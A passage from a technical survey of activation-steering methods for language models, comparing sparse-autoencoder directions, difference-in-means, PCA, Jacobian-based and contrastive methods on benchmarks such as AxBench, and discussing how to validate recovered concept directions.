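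For example, suppose 50 of 1,000 posts have the tag "baseball", so c is about 53. One direction finds 40 of them but also wrongly picks out 10 other posts. Another finds only 20 but picks out no others. The broad direction has the higher ordinary score, 0.80 to 0.57, while the narrow one has the higher calibrated score, 0.57 to 0.13. Jørgensen and Hansen think the calibrated score works because people often leave out tags for topics they mention only in passing. A strict score favours directions that respond to posts mainly about the topic.

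To steer, they set the direction's coefficient to a fixed value α instead of adding a fixed amount:

h′ = h + (α − y)z

Here z is the direction and y is its current coefficient, so text that already contains the concept is steered less. On several forums, the average steering score was below prompting's and about level with LoRA's, which had been about 0.6 on Gemma-2-9B in AxBench.

Tuning the strength for each direction probably explains little of the gain. Jørgensen and Hansen write that AxBench used one strength for all directions, but the AxBench paper describes choosing a separate strength for each concept and method. Jørgensen and Hansen did tune more carefully, using 20 instructions per direction instead of 10. But when they tested 100 random SAE directions with their Neuronpedia labels, the scores were close to those in AxBench. If tuning were the main cause of the gain, those directions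 should have improved too.

With the original Neuronpedia labels for both groups, the directions the procedure picked steered better than randomly chosen ones. This held even without the output-score filter, which added only a modest gain. SAE sparsity made little difference.

Prompting also scored higher with the tags than with the Neuronpedia descriptions. Prompting doesn't use the SAE, so the simpler labels must have helped as well. Either "baseball" is easier for the model to write about than a typical Neuronpedia label, or it is easier for the judge to recognise.

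This weakens the comparison with LoRA, whose score comes from the AxBench concepts. LoRA might also have improved if Jørgensen and Hansen had trained it on the tags.

The procedure also needs labels again. Posts with and without a tag are a contrast set, even though people wrote and tagged them for other reasons. One could steer with the average activation of the tagged posts minus that of the untagged ones. Jørgensen and Hansen didn't include this baseline, so their results show that labelled text can be used to find good SAE directions, but not that these work better than a difference vector computed from the same text. They also kept 50 pairs, so the average covers only the tags for which the SAE had a good match.

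The method doesn't seem to generalise easily. It was tuned on layer 32 and seven of the forums, and still worked at layer 17 and on the other four. But public SAEs didn't steer Llama-3.1-8B well. The judge also made mistakes under the scoring scheme that both studies used. With a "cavalry" direction active, the model changed a sentence about a chicken into one about a horse, and the judge gave it 0 for the concept.

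### The same paired prompts, used in two ways

Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, used one set of paired prompts to build both kinds of direction. To steer towards lowercase text, for example, each prompt appears with and without an instruction to write in lowercase. Difference-in-means subtracts the mean activation without the instruction from the mean activation with it. The SAE method lists the directions with the largest coefficients at the last token of each prompt, removes those that appear both with and without the instruction, and tries the rest one at a time.

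The table shows how often the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B then followed the format. The steered model never saw the instruction.

| Format | Written instruction | Difference-in-means | Best SAE direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSON | – | 97.6% | 43.9% |
| Lowercase | 80.0% | 95.6% | 92.2% |
| Uppercase | 70.1% | 65.5% | 81.6% |

Across ten languages, factorised and contrast-built directions were about equally good at making the model reply in the requested language. When the instruction was to include a particular word, the same SAE directions were active with and without the instruction, so the procedure found no direction to steer with.

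Searching Neuronpedia's labels would have found the JSON direction, whose label mentions JSON, but probably not the uppercase direction or the better lowercase direction, which were both found using paired prompts. Neuronpedia labels the uppercase direction as phrases about rules and restrictions in user agreements, and the lowercase one as punctuation in conversation.

Xie also tried to make the base versions of Gemma reason step by step through arithmetic problems. The positive prompts contained eight worked examples and the negative prompts contained none. Constant steering with an SAE direction made the model repeat one word ("Since Since Since"), so Xie let the strength fade as the model wrote:

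αₜ = α / (1 + ωt)ᵏ

where t counts the generated tokens from 0. With α = 400, ω = 0.5 and k = 3, the strength is 400 at the first token, 50 at the third and about 3 at the ninth. Nearly all of the push lands on the first few words.

The table gives the share of problems whose output contains the correct answer. GSM8K and SVAMP are sets of school-level word problems. The "added word" column gives the results of appending one word to the prompt without steering, "Since" for the smaller model and "to" for the larger.

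| Model and test | No steering | Difference-in-means | SAE direction | Added word | Eight worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, GSM8K | 5.8% | 13.0% | 18.9% | 18.4% | 27.3% |
| 9B, GSM8K | 22.4% | 58.7% | 52.2% | 51.6% | 69.7% |
| 2B, SVAMP | 39.7% | 42.2% | 43.5% | 44.2% | 48.5% |
| 9B, SVAMP | 64.7% | 56.0% | 70.8% | 68.3% | 80.6% |

Xie reports in the abstract that SAEs outperform activation differences on these benchmarks. They did in three of the four rows here, but difference-in-means scored 6.5 points higher on GSM8K with the larger model. The SAE results are also nearly the same as those for the added word. SVAMP has 1,000 problems, so each percentage has a standard error of about 1.5 points, and a gap of 2.5 could be noise. Difference-in-means was also close to the added word on the larger model, which began its answers with "First" and scored 58.7% on GSM8K, compared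 with 58.2% when Xie added "First" to the prompt.

These directions seem to work by changing how the answer begins, a real but much narrower effect than making a whole reply formal. Xie ran each test once. The two SAE results for the larger model use different values of k, each the best of those compared on that test, which may favour the SAE slightly.

### Fifteen dictionaries in an astronomical model

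The three comparisons above all used existing public SAEs. In *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model*, Kendiukhov (2026) trained 15 SAEs and gave every steering vector the same length. The model, AION-1, is a transformer that estimates properties of galaxies from images. It can also read a map that marks where a survey's software detected an object. When Kendiukhov shifted this map by 25 pixels without changing the image, the estimated brightness of a typical galaxy fell by 79%.

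The task was to undo this error by adding one vector halfway through the model's encoder. Recovery is 0% if the brightness estimate stays where the shifted map put it, and 100% if it returns to its value with the correct map. This measure is more objective than a judge's rating, but it covers only one behaviour in a model that doesn't write text.

Kendiukhov trained the dictionaries on 576,000 activations, half with the correct map and half with the shifted one, and built each steering vector from the dictionary directions whose coefficients differed most between the two conditions. Labels again entered at the selection step. The dictionaries had 2,048, 8,192 or 32,768 directions, of which 16, 32 or 64 were active at a time. For 32 active directions, Kendiukhov trained three dictionaries of each size from different random seeds. Recovery on 192 new galaxies was:

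| Vector | 16 active | 32 active | 64 active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary of 2,048 | 38.7% | 62.8%, 63.9%, 45.5% | 63.0% |
| Dictionary of 8,192 | 37.4% | 31.5%, 26.0%, 34.2% | 53.5% |
| Dictionary of 32,768 | 74.7% | 54.2%, 69.7%, 52.2% | 36.4% |
| PCA with as many components | 68.1% | 72.4% | 73.4% |

Difference-in-means recovered 64.3% and a random vector 13.4%. All 15 dictionaries beat the random vector, but only two beat difference-in-means, and only one of those beat PCA.

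Changing the random seed moved recovery by up to 18.4 points, from 45.5% to 63.9%. This exceeds the 12-point gap between the median dictionary (52.2%) and difference-in-means. A study that trained one dictionary of 32,768 directions with 32 active could have reported that dictionaries beat or lose to difference-in-means, depending on the seed. Kendiukhov notes that training on this hardware wasn't exactly repeatable even with a fixed seed, so some of the spread comes from that.

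Reconstruction error, the usual criterion for choosing a dictionary, didn't identify the dictionaries that steered well. The one that reconstructed activations best, leaving 2.3% of the variance unexplained, recovered 53.5%. The one that steered best left 6.7% unexplained, and only a tenth of its directions were ever active.

The setup here favoured PCA. Half of the activations came from each condition, which adds a variance of ‖d‖²/4 along d, the difference between the two averages. Each galaxy appeared in both conditions, so the mix of galaxies was the same in each. PCA could also use 16 to 64 components, whereas in AxBench it had one. The strong result therefore doesn't show that the first component of ordinary text would steer well.

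Kendiukhov compared vectors of equal length, with the strength fixed in advance at four times the basic vector. At six times or more, even a random vector recovered up to 48%, so comparing each method's best result over all strengths would have credited directions with effects that came from the vector's size.

### Ranking directions by their effect on later layers

Another label-free approach ignores how activations are distributed and looks for directions that change the model's later computation the most. MELBO (2024), short for "mechanistically eliciting latent behaviours", adds a vector θ at an early layer and adjusts it by gradient ascent to

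maximise Σₜ ‖hₜ(θ) − hₜ(0)‖² subject to ‖θ‖ = R

hₜ(θ) is the activation of token t at a chosen later layer when θ is present, and hₜ(0) is the same activation without it. The general version allows other powers of the distance and sums over several prompts, but one prompt can be enough. The length R has to be fixed because a longer vector would otherwise always score higher, and choosing it involves the same trade-off as choosing the strength α. Different random starts lead to different vectors, and one can also require each new vector to be perpendicular to the earlier ones. Someone then reads the steered text to see what each vector does. The follow-up *Deep Causal Transcoding* trains a small network to approximate the effect of such changes across ten or more layers, and uses the network's input directions as steering vectors.

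*Power Steering*, a forum post from March 2026, replaces the optimisation with a linear approximation. Adding a small vector θ at the earlier layer changes the later layer's activation by about Jθ, where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the later activation with respect to the earlier one. The unit vector that maximises ‖Jθ‖ is the first right singular vector of J, and each subsequent one maximises ‖Jθ‖ among unit vectors perpendicular to those before it.

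Suppose activations have two entries, and a later layer moves 0.5 units for each unit of change in the first and 3 units for each unit of change in the second. If the first entry varies a lot across ordinary text and the second varies little, PCA returns the first. The Jacobian method returns the second, because changing it moves that layer more.

The full Jacobian would be expensive to compute, so the method uses power iteration. It starts from a random v and repeats

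v ← JᵀJv / ‖JᵀJv‖

In the example, JᵀJ multiplies the first entry by 0.25 and the second by 9. A single step from (0.8, 0.6) gives (0.04, 1.00) after rescaling to unit length. Automatic differentiation computes these products without writing out J. Finding 12 vectors for a pair of layers takes about 15 passes through the model, so one can try every pair. The sign of each vector is arbitrary, as in PCA, so one has to test both signs.

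*Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors* (Ayyub and Strand, listed for ICML 2026) compares its method with MELBO and contrast-built vectors on Qwen3-14B, using seven of Anthropic's evaluations for risks from advanced AI. The two label-free methods, Jacobian singular vectors and MELBO, steered the target behaviour more strongly than contrast-built vectors did, and their effects carried over better to the other evaluations. The two were close when measured by the scores of the first answer token, but MELBO had a modest advantage when a judge rated generated text.

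The forum post describes an earlier comparison on the same model, which tested corrigibility, meaning that the model accepts correction and shutdown. The contrast-built vector came from 150 prompts and acted at layer 22. MELBO and Power Steering each used one prompt, acted at layer 7 and measured the effect at layer 32. Each produced 12 vectors, and the one from each set that moved the answers furthest and most evenly as the strength grew went forward to the main test.

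Both label-free methods then steered more strongly. But at high steering strengths the model often gave no clear answer, which never happened with the contrast-built vector.

Choosing among 12 vectors gave the label-free methods an advantage, and it required labelled questions to identify which answers count as corrigible. A Power Steering variant that used 32 prompts instead of one performed about the same, so using a single prompt doesn't seem to have limited performance.

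The method appears to work best where the model is already inclined towards two competing behaviours, or has an ability it isn't using. In one test, Qwen3-1.7B-Base was copying the pattern of earlier answers instead of calculating. A search over 378 pairs of layers found a vector that raised its accuracy from about 6% to 90%. On further problems of the same type, the model scored 80% with that vector and 7.5% without it. On hard word problems, where the model already did well, steering lowered accuracy from 79% to 68%. On stories and code, the vectors mostly changed format and style.

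Directions with strong effects aren't always useful for steering. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) measured how sharply a model's behaviour responds to small changes in a steering vector along different directions. The most sensitive directions were "catastrophic", because their effect on the output depends on the later layers' Jacobian, which varies erratically between inputs. A singular vector from one prompt may therefore have a quite different effect on the next. Ayyub and Strand found good transfer between evaluations, but all seven covered a fairly narrow topic, the behaviour of advanced AI.

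### Why the studies disagree

The choice of layer explains some of the conflict. Xie steered at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B, the two layers where difference-in-means had only a small lead in AxBench, so a near tie is less surprising there than at the earlier layers.

The contrast baseline can also steer the wrong way, as it did at most layers on three of four tasks in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*. Any method can look good compared with a baseline at a badly chosen layer. This could also affect the corrigibility test, which took layer 22 from earlier experiments, although that layer had worked before.

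The studies also average over different concepts. AxBench includes all 500 sampled concepts, even those for which the SAE direction does nothing. Jørgensen and Hansen average over their 50 best matches. The SNMF and region-centroid tests by Shafran and colleagues took their concepts from the directions the methods found. Someone who wants to steer one particular concept needs an average over a list fixed in advance, with a score of zero whenever the method has no suitable direction. AxBench comes closest, but its list came from an SAE.

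Strength is hard to equalise. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) points out that giving all vectors the same length within a layer doesn't make their strengths comparable across layers or models, because activations themselves differ in size. It measures a push relative to its surroundings:

η = |α| × average length of the steering vectors / typical length of an activation at that layer

A steering push of length 25 is half as long as an activation of length 50 but only a tenth as long as one of length 250. The corrigibility test used strengths from −25 to 25 for vectors at layers 7 and 22, so the same strength could disturb activations much more at one layer than at the other. This may be one reason the label-free vectors steered more strongly and produced more unclear answers. Tuning the strength separately for each vector avoids this problem but takes more work. *Towards Steering without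 Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists the need for such tuning as a limitation of trained steering vectors too.

AxBench tuned the strength of each vector separately, trying 14 settings multiplied by the largest activity recorded for that direction. The range of strengths therefore differed between vectors. The maximum came from the benchmark's own texts for difference-in-means and from Neuronpedia for SAE directions. If the Neuronpedia maximum was unusually high or low, all 14 settings may have been far from the best strength. Kendiukhov avoided this by giving the vectors from every method the same length. This compares the directions more cleanly but can penalise a vector that works best at another strength.

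## Can factorisation improve contrast sets instead of replacing them?

A difference-in-means vector captures the wanted concept along with everything else that differs between the two sides of its contrast set. Factorising activations on ordinary text may not produce a factor for that concept. Some methods combine the two approaches by factorising the differences between positive and negative activations. A rough contrast set limits the search to what differs between its two sides, and the factorisation is meant to separate those differences into single concepts.

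### PCA on paired differences

The idea goes back at least to Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*. To find an honesty direction, they ran a chat model on the same statements twice, once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to be dishonest. They subtracted the dishonest activation from the honest one at each token of the reply, flipped the sign of every other difference, and took the first principal component. Between 5 and 128 examples were typically enough.

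The sign flip matters because PCA subtracts the average first, and here the average is the direction we want. The toy contrast set from the first section had formal replies at (4, 2) and (6, 4) and casual ones at (1, 2) and (3, 2), where the first entry tracks formality and the second length. The paired differences are (3, 0) and (3, 2), and their average is (3, 1). Subtracting it leaves (0, −1) and (0, 1), so the first component tracks only length. If we flip the sign of the second difference, we have (3, 0) and (−3, −2), which become (3, 1) and (−3, −1) after centring. The first component then points exactly along the mean difference.

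With many pairs, the flipped differences average close to zero, and PCA in effect finds the top eigenvector of

M = mmᵀ + C

where m is the mean difference and C is the covariance of the differences around it. The first component points along m only if m is an eigenvector of C, as when the differences scatter equally in every direction, and M has no larger eigenvalue. Suppose half of a large set of pairs differ by (3, 6) and the other half by (3, −4). The mean is still (3, 1), but the first component is about (0.17, 0.99), which is mostly length.

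The two texts in each pair also have to be similar apart from the target concept. If texts are paired at random, their activation differences have twice the covariance of the activations, so PCA returns the same components for both. Zou and colleagues found that pairing could help when the texts matched in this way.

In their tests on the concept of utility (how desirable a situation is), PCA, K-means and difference-in-means all did well. Steering Llama-2-13B-Chat with the honesty component raised its accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, from 35.9% to 42.4%. Computing a new activation difference for each question raised accuracy to 54.0%, but took more than three times as much computation. They also warn that a few runs did much worse when the examples in the small sample happened to share a superficial feature, which the first component then captured.

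Im and Li found that PCA on differences steered much less effectively than difference-in-means. Averaged over their seven behaviours, the probability of the answer showing the behaviour was 71% when they steered towards it with difference-in-means and 23% when they steered away. With PCA, the probabilities were 53% and 42%. For refusal, PCA gave 64% and 63%, so the component hardly affected the model. GPT-4 also rated responses to open-ended questions from 1 to 10. The rating when steering towards a behaviour minus the rating when steering away ranged from −0.5 to 0.1 points with PCA, and from 0.2 to 2.7 with difference-in-means.

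Two choices probably contributed to the gap. Im and Li's version of the method doesn't flip signs, so centring removes the mean difference. They also scaled the component to length 1 and multiplied it by at most 3, while the difference-in-means vector kept its raw length, so the component may have steered too weakly.

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, avoided both problems. They subtracted the average negative activation from each positive one, took the SVD without centring, and tuned the strength of every method's vector. On Gemma-2-9B, this approach scored 0.44 on AxBench concepts and 78.4 out of 100 on emotions, while difference-in-means scored 0.48 and 78.9. So the first component of uncentred PCA steers much like difference-in-means, and presumably mixes in much the same unwanted concepts.

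### Why an ordinary SAE misreads a steering vector

Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) showed in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* why splitting a mixed steering vector with an existing SAE goes wrong. They built a difference-in-means vector for corrigibility from 340 prompt pairs, using layer 14 of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B, and passed it through a public SAE.

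An SAE computes the coefficients of a vector v as ReLU(Wv + b). The steering vector was much shorter than a normal activation, so Wv was small and the bias b largely determined the result. To check this, Mayne and colleagues encoded a vector of zeros, which contains no concepts. Four of its five strongest directions were also among the five strongest for the corrigibility vector. The top direction had a coefficient of 89 for the zeros and 95 for the corrigibility vector.

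Lengthening the vector doesn't help. Activations contain large parts that are present whatever the text is about, and an SAE learns biases that cancel them. For example, ordinary activations are strongly negative along that top direction, and a bias of about 86 offsets this. Subtracting one set of activations from another removes the common part, so the bias has nothing to cancel, and rescaling the result can't restore that part.

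The second problem is that a steering vector should have negative coefficients on some SAE directions, but ReLU sets these to zero, so the directions look irrelevant. Of the SAE directions that were active on either side of the contrast set, 51.2% were more active on the negative side. Moving away from a direction can also produce false positives. One direction that was active on the negative examples had a cosine similarity of −0.82 with another that was rarely active on either side. Moving away from the first means moving towards the second, so the encoder gives the second a large coefficient.

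Mayne and colleagues propose encoding the positive and negative activations separately and subtracting the coefficients. The SAE then receives the kind of input it was trained on, and the differences can be negative, but the SAE's reconstruction error is added twice. Kendiukhov's vectors for the astronomical model came from a similar comparison of coefficients, and most did worse than difference-in-means. SAEs may still be useful for removing noise from a vector. *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that this raised steering success rates by 4–16% across six concepts.

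### Training a dictionary on shifts

Another response is to train the autoencoder on differences between activations from the start, as *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) does. The two texts in each pair may differ in several unknown concepts at once. For example, a formal English email about a contract and a casual French one about the same contract differ in formality and language but share a topic, so the difference between their activations contains only formality and language.

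For a difference d, the model computes coefficients y = Wd + b and rebuilds d from Zy plus a bias, choosing the parameters to

minimise the average of ‖d − Zy‖² subject to the average of Σ|yⱼ| being at most β

It has no ReLU, so coefficients can be negative, and its biases fit differences because it never sees anything else.

Joshi and colleagues prove that the columns of Z recover the changing concepts' directions, up to order and scale, under these conditions:

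- Activations are linear functions of the concepts.
- The directions of the concepts that change are linearly independent, so there can be at most as many as an activation has entries.
- The changes are varied enough to cover every combination of these concepts.
- For each concept, the pairs in which it stays fixed include changes in every other concept, and the sizes of the changes vary continuously.

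The proof limits the average number of non-zero coefficients per pair, rather than their total size, to the true average number of concepts that change. Suppose a third of pairs differ only in formality, a third only in legal language, and a third in both by unrelated amounts. The true directions need an average of 4/3 non-zero coefficients per pair. The sum and difference of the two directions fit the data equally well but need two for every pair, so the limit rules them out.

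The conditions exclude data in which two concepts always change together, and difference-in-means can't separate those concepts. Nobody knows the right limit for real text or how many concepts change in it. In their language model experiments, Joshi and colleagues used as many directions as the activation has entries.

They measured recovery by how strongly the learned coefficients correlate with known concept labels, with 1 as a perfect score. The results for Gemma-2-2B's last layer include a linear probe trained on the labels:

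| Data | Trained on shifts | Public SAE | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single words, language changes | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Single words, two correlated concepts | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Truthfulness | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Biographies | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.97 |

The gain is clearest on single words with correlated concepts, using data the researchers built to suit the theory. On realistic text, the advantage over the public SAE is small or noisy. The refusal score varied by 0.04 between runs, and the biography score by 0.21.

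Most of the steering tests generate no text and only compare the steered activation with the activation of a target text. In one test that does generate text, the model continued prompts about male-dominated professions, and the learned direction produced female pronouns at a lower steering strength than the public SAE's direction. The researchers used gender labels to pick the learned direction and added it at the last layer, where it can do little except change the probabilities of the next word.

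Joshi and colleagues suggest that any two prompts from a dataset can form a pair. However, two random texts may differ in more concepts than an activation has entries, which would break the second condition. Their tests used existing contrastive pairs.

### Splitting a steering vector into 16 directions

Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, build on this to ask what a particular difference-in-means vector contains. Their procedure starts with two collections of prompts and replies, such as biomedical questions and general instructions:

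1. Record the activation of every reply token in both collections. Match each positive activation with the negative one in the same batch that has the highest cosine similarity, and subtract.
2. Train an SAE with 16 directions on the differences, with four active on average.
3. Steer the model with each direction on ten general instructions, and have GPT-5.4 describe how the replies differ from unsteered ones.
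4. Have judge models discard directions that are unrelated to the positive collection, don't reliably produce the described effect on 128 new instructions, or duplicate another direction.

The matching in step 1 is meant to cancel the effect of the token itself, so that the difference mostly reflects context. This addresses the leakage that Shafran and colleagues suspected in their contrast baseline.

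The SAE has no decoder bias and doesn't centre its inputs, because a bias or centring could absorb the mean difference, as in the PCA example. Its coefficients can't be negative, but training on differences lets it learn a direction that points away from a concept. An ordinary SAE is less likely to learn one, because it trains on activations that contain concepts, not on differences that subtract them. Hiramatsu and colleagues rescaled the difference-in-means vectors to the average length of the training differences and encoded them with the SAE. The reconstructions had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with the originals and used 9 to 14 of the 16 directions, so the vectors were mixtures of most of the directions.

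At layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B, the biomedical vector split into cell signalling, medical treatment, research studies and disease. To test whether each direction has a consistent effect, a judge named the main concept that steering added to each of 128 replies, and the researchers averaged the cosine similarity between embeddings of those names. They repeated this for two models, two layers and two datasets, and compared the SAE with an SVD of the same differences and with differences drawn at random. Averaged over these eight settings, the results were:

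| Source of directions | Candidates | Passed the filter | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means | – | – | 0.23 |
| SAE on differences | 128 | 36 | 0.40 |
| SVD of differences, both signs | 256 | 29 | 0.41 |
| Random single differences | 128 | 13 | 0.30 |

The filter explains part of the gain, because even random differences that passed it were more consistent than difference-in-means on average. The SAE contributed by supplying more directions that passed. In one setting, raising the number of directions from 16 to 128 increased the number that passed from 7 to 33 for the SAE, but only from 7 to 11 for the SVD. The SVD directions were as consistent as the SAE's but less relevant to the data. For biomedical text, some of them were about climate change and environmental damage.

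Consistency mainly measures how narrow a direction is. Only one difference-in-means vector beat the average SAE direction, and it did so because it was almost entirely about cyberattacks, although it came from data on unsafe replies in general. Someone who wants biomedical language may prefer a vector that steers the model towards inflammation on one prompt and clinical trials on another. The score also ignores fluency, and the judge listed "repetitive gibberish text" among the concepts for one direction. Removing one unwanted direction from a difference-in-means vector gave more direct evidence that the split is meaningful, because the model's behaviour changed as the direction's label predicted, though mainly at the earlier layer.

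A second random seed gave broadly similar concepts but different numbers of them, and Hiramatsu and colleagues don't claim that the decomposition is unique.

### Filtering a contrast with other concepts

Xenos and colleagues keep a single steering vector and use factorisation to remove the unwanted parts. Their method, contrastive covariance steering, starts with example texts for the target concept t and for several other concepts. It averages the activations over each text, then computes the average μ_c for each concept and the average g of those averages. For every concept it also computes

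S_c = average of (h − g)(h − g)ᵀ over the texts of concept c

which measures how far that concept's texts lie from g in each direction. It then combines these matrices into

A = S_t − r × (average of S_c over the other concepts)

and takes the k eigenvectors of A with the largest eigenvalues. Along these directions, the target's texts lie far from g while the other concepts' texts stay close. If these eigenvectors are the columns of W, the steering direction is

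v = WWᵀ(μ_t − g)

which keeps only the part of the target's shift that lies in their span. The solution needs no training, and r sets how heavily variation in the other concepts counts against a direction.

In the toy model, suppose the formal texts average 3 in formality and 1 in length relative to g, with variances of 1 and 3. Suppose the other concepts' texts have mean squares of 1 in formality and 12 in length, because their lengths vary a lot. The unfiltered shift then contains 0.33 units of length per unit of formality. Filtering with k = 1 reduces this to 0.17 at r = 1 and 0.08 at r = 3. At r = 0, which ignores the other concepts, filtering increases it to 0.41.

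Xenos and colleagues tested this on a real model by drawing about 90% of the examples for ten AxBench concepts from a single topic. The unfiltered vector then had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the topic direction, and its steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306. The filtered vector had a similarity of 0.07 and scored 0.543, close to the 0.583 they got by deleting the topic direction by hand.

Across three models and four benchmarks, the method beat every other steering method in all 12 comparisons. On AxBench concepts it scored 75% to 151% higher than difference-in-means, but prompting did better than both. In a blind test, 23 people gave its replies an average score of 1.01 out of 2, the same as the judge model's average, and ranked five methods in the same order as the judge model.

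Part of the margin comes from tuning. Xenos and colleagues chose the settings for each concept by cross-validation on the evaluation prompts, and AxBench supplies only ten per concept. With k = 32 and r = 1 throughout, the score on Gemma-2-9B fell from 0.84 to 0.70, still well above the 0.48 for difference-in-means. Projection also improved an ordinary difference-in-means vector by 0.28 to 0.36, so the gain doesn't depend on measuring the shift from g.

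The filter removes only directions along which the other concepts vary. If every formal example were a contract and no other concept's examples involved law, the filter would leave legal language in the formality vector.

### How much work each method leaves

All of these methods need some kind of contrast, but the contrast can be rougher than a set of matched pairs:

| Method | What someone must supply | What remains afterwards |
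|---|---|---|
| PCA on differences | 5–128 examples, ideally in matched pairs | Choosing the sign and layer with a few labelled examples |
| Ordinary SAE on each side | A contrast set | Reading the labels of the directions that differ |
| Autoencoder on shifts (Joshi and colleagues) | Pairs that differ in several unknown concepts | Steering with each direction to find out what it does |
| SAE on matched differences (Hiramatsu and colleagues) | Two large collections, one with the broad concept | Naming and filtering 16 or more directions |
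| Contrastive covariance | Labelled texts for the target and several other concepts | Tuning r, k and the strength |

Hiramatsu and colleagues sampled 8,192 prompts with replies from each dataset, though they could take these from existing collections. Naming and checking each of the 16 directions takes up to 138 steered replies, slightly more than scoring an SNMF factor did. Judge models do nearly all of the naming and checking, and there are no human labels to compare their descriptions with.

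Contrastive covariance needs the most labelled text for a single concept, but the same comparison texts can be reused for every new target. In a test on 20 concepts, comparing against 5 to 10 other concepts gave most of the benefit, and scores fell slightly when the pool grew to 50. With AxBench's 72 positive examples per concept, ten other concepts would add 720 texts.

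## How can one tell that a recovered direction is real?

Nobody has a list of a language model's true concept directions, so researchers have to test a recovered direction indirectly. Calling a direction real can mean that it summarises a regular pattern in the activations, that adding it changes the output predictably, or that it carries information the model itself uses. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a direction can steer well even if the model never uses it.

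The tests below run roughly from the weakest evidence to the strongest:

| Test | What a pass shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Low reconstruction error | The factors together summarise the activations | Which of many equally good sets of directions is right |
| Readable label | The texts that activate the direction have something in common | Whether the direction affects the output |
| Detection on new text | The label predicts when the direction is active | Other concepts that occur in the same texts |
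| Effect on output | Adding the direction changes the text as labelled | Judging errors, and effects that any large push would have |
| Larger effect than random vectors of the same length | The effect depends on where the vector points | Damage, and unwanted concepts that come with it |
| Little damage to other abilities | The direction is usable | Whether the model itself uses it |
| Reappearance with a new seed or dataset | The direction isn't an accident of one run | Mistakes that the method makes every time |

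A factor that mixes formality with legal language, like the one in the toy model, could pass all of these tests. To detect the mixture, one has to check for legal language in replies that should only be formal.

### Random parts with good scores

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reconstruction error shows that an SAE has found the true directions. The test used artificial activations with 100 entries, each a sum of about 20 out of 3,200 known directions, and gave every SAE the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When some directions were much more frequent than others, four SAE designs all explained about 71% of the variance. However, a Top-k SAE recovered 43% of the true directions, while the other three recovered 7–9%, almost all of them the most frequent. Explained variance therefore did not show which SAE had recovered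 more. Recovery may be easier on real models, where a typical SAE uses fewer active directions relative to the number of entries.

They then trained SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and replaced parts of them with random ones. In the "frozen decoder" version, the directions stay at their random starting values, and training only adjusts when each one is active. In the "frozen encoder" version, the reading vectors stay random. The "soft-frozen decoder" lets each direction move, but only while its cosine similarity with its random starting value is at least 0.8. With 160 active directions per token, the scores were:

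| SAE | Variance explained | Probing with one coefficient | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen SAE's labels scored almost as well as the fully trained SAE's, averaging 0.88 against 0.90. Guessing scores 0.5 on both labelling and probing. SAEBench's causal editing test involves changing one attribute of an entity without changing its others.

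The abstract's claim that the baselines match trained SAEs is based on the best baseline for each metric. No single baseline matches them on every metric. Across two models and three layers, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing.

The soft-frozen version is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random starting vector can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a concept, because the starting vector and the concept are nearly perpendicular and 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Unrelated directions in Gemma typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so 0.6 leaves room to learn a lot. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that there is practically no chance that a true concept direction has a similarity of 0.8 or more to any random starting vector, but that doesn't rule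 out these partial matches.

The frozen decoder is the more worrying result for steering. Probing uses only the coefficients, not the directions, so an SAE whose directions are all random vectors can score 0.69, compared with 0.72 for the trained one. Causal editing does use the directions, and freezing the decoder lowered that score from 0.72 to 0.55. But at layer 19 all versions, including the trained one, scored between 0.49 and 0.51, so the metric doesn't distinguish them there.

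Other factorisations need the same kind of baseline, because researchers score them on the same metrics. The human audit of ICA components and the detection test for SNMF factors both lacked one. A good baseline keeps everything in the method except the rule that is supposed to find the concepts. For ICA, one can randomly rotate the whitened activations, and for PCA, the top k components within the subspace they span. Both rotations leave the reconstruction error unchanged. For SNMF, one can fix Z to random groups of neurons and fit only Y. If label quality and probing scores hardly drop under the baseline, they are not evidence that the method's constraint helps find concepts.

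### How far to trust TPP

ICA's best result against public SAEs came on targeted probe perturbation (TPP), which scores how cleanly one can remove a topic from an activation. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) repeated the test five times on one public SAE, changing only the test's random seed. With 50 directions removed, the score averaged 0.094 with a standard deviation of 0.021. Two single-run scores would have to differ by about 0.083, nearly as much as the average score itself, for the difference to mean much.

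TPP also fell as SAEs received more training. With 50 or more directions removed, it fell for every SAE Chanin tested, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better.

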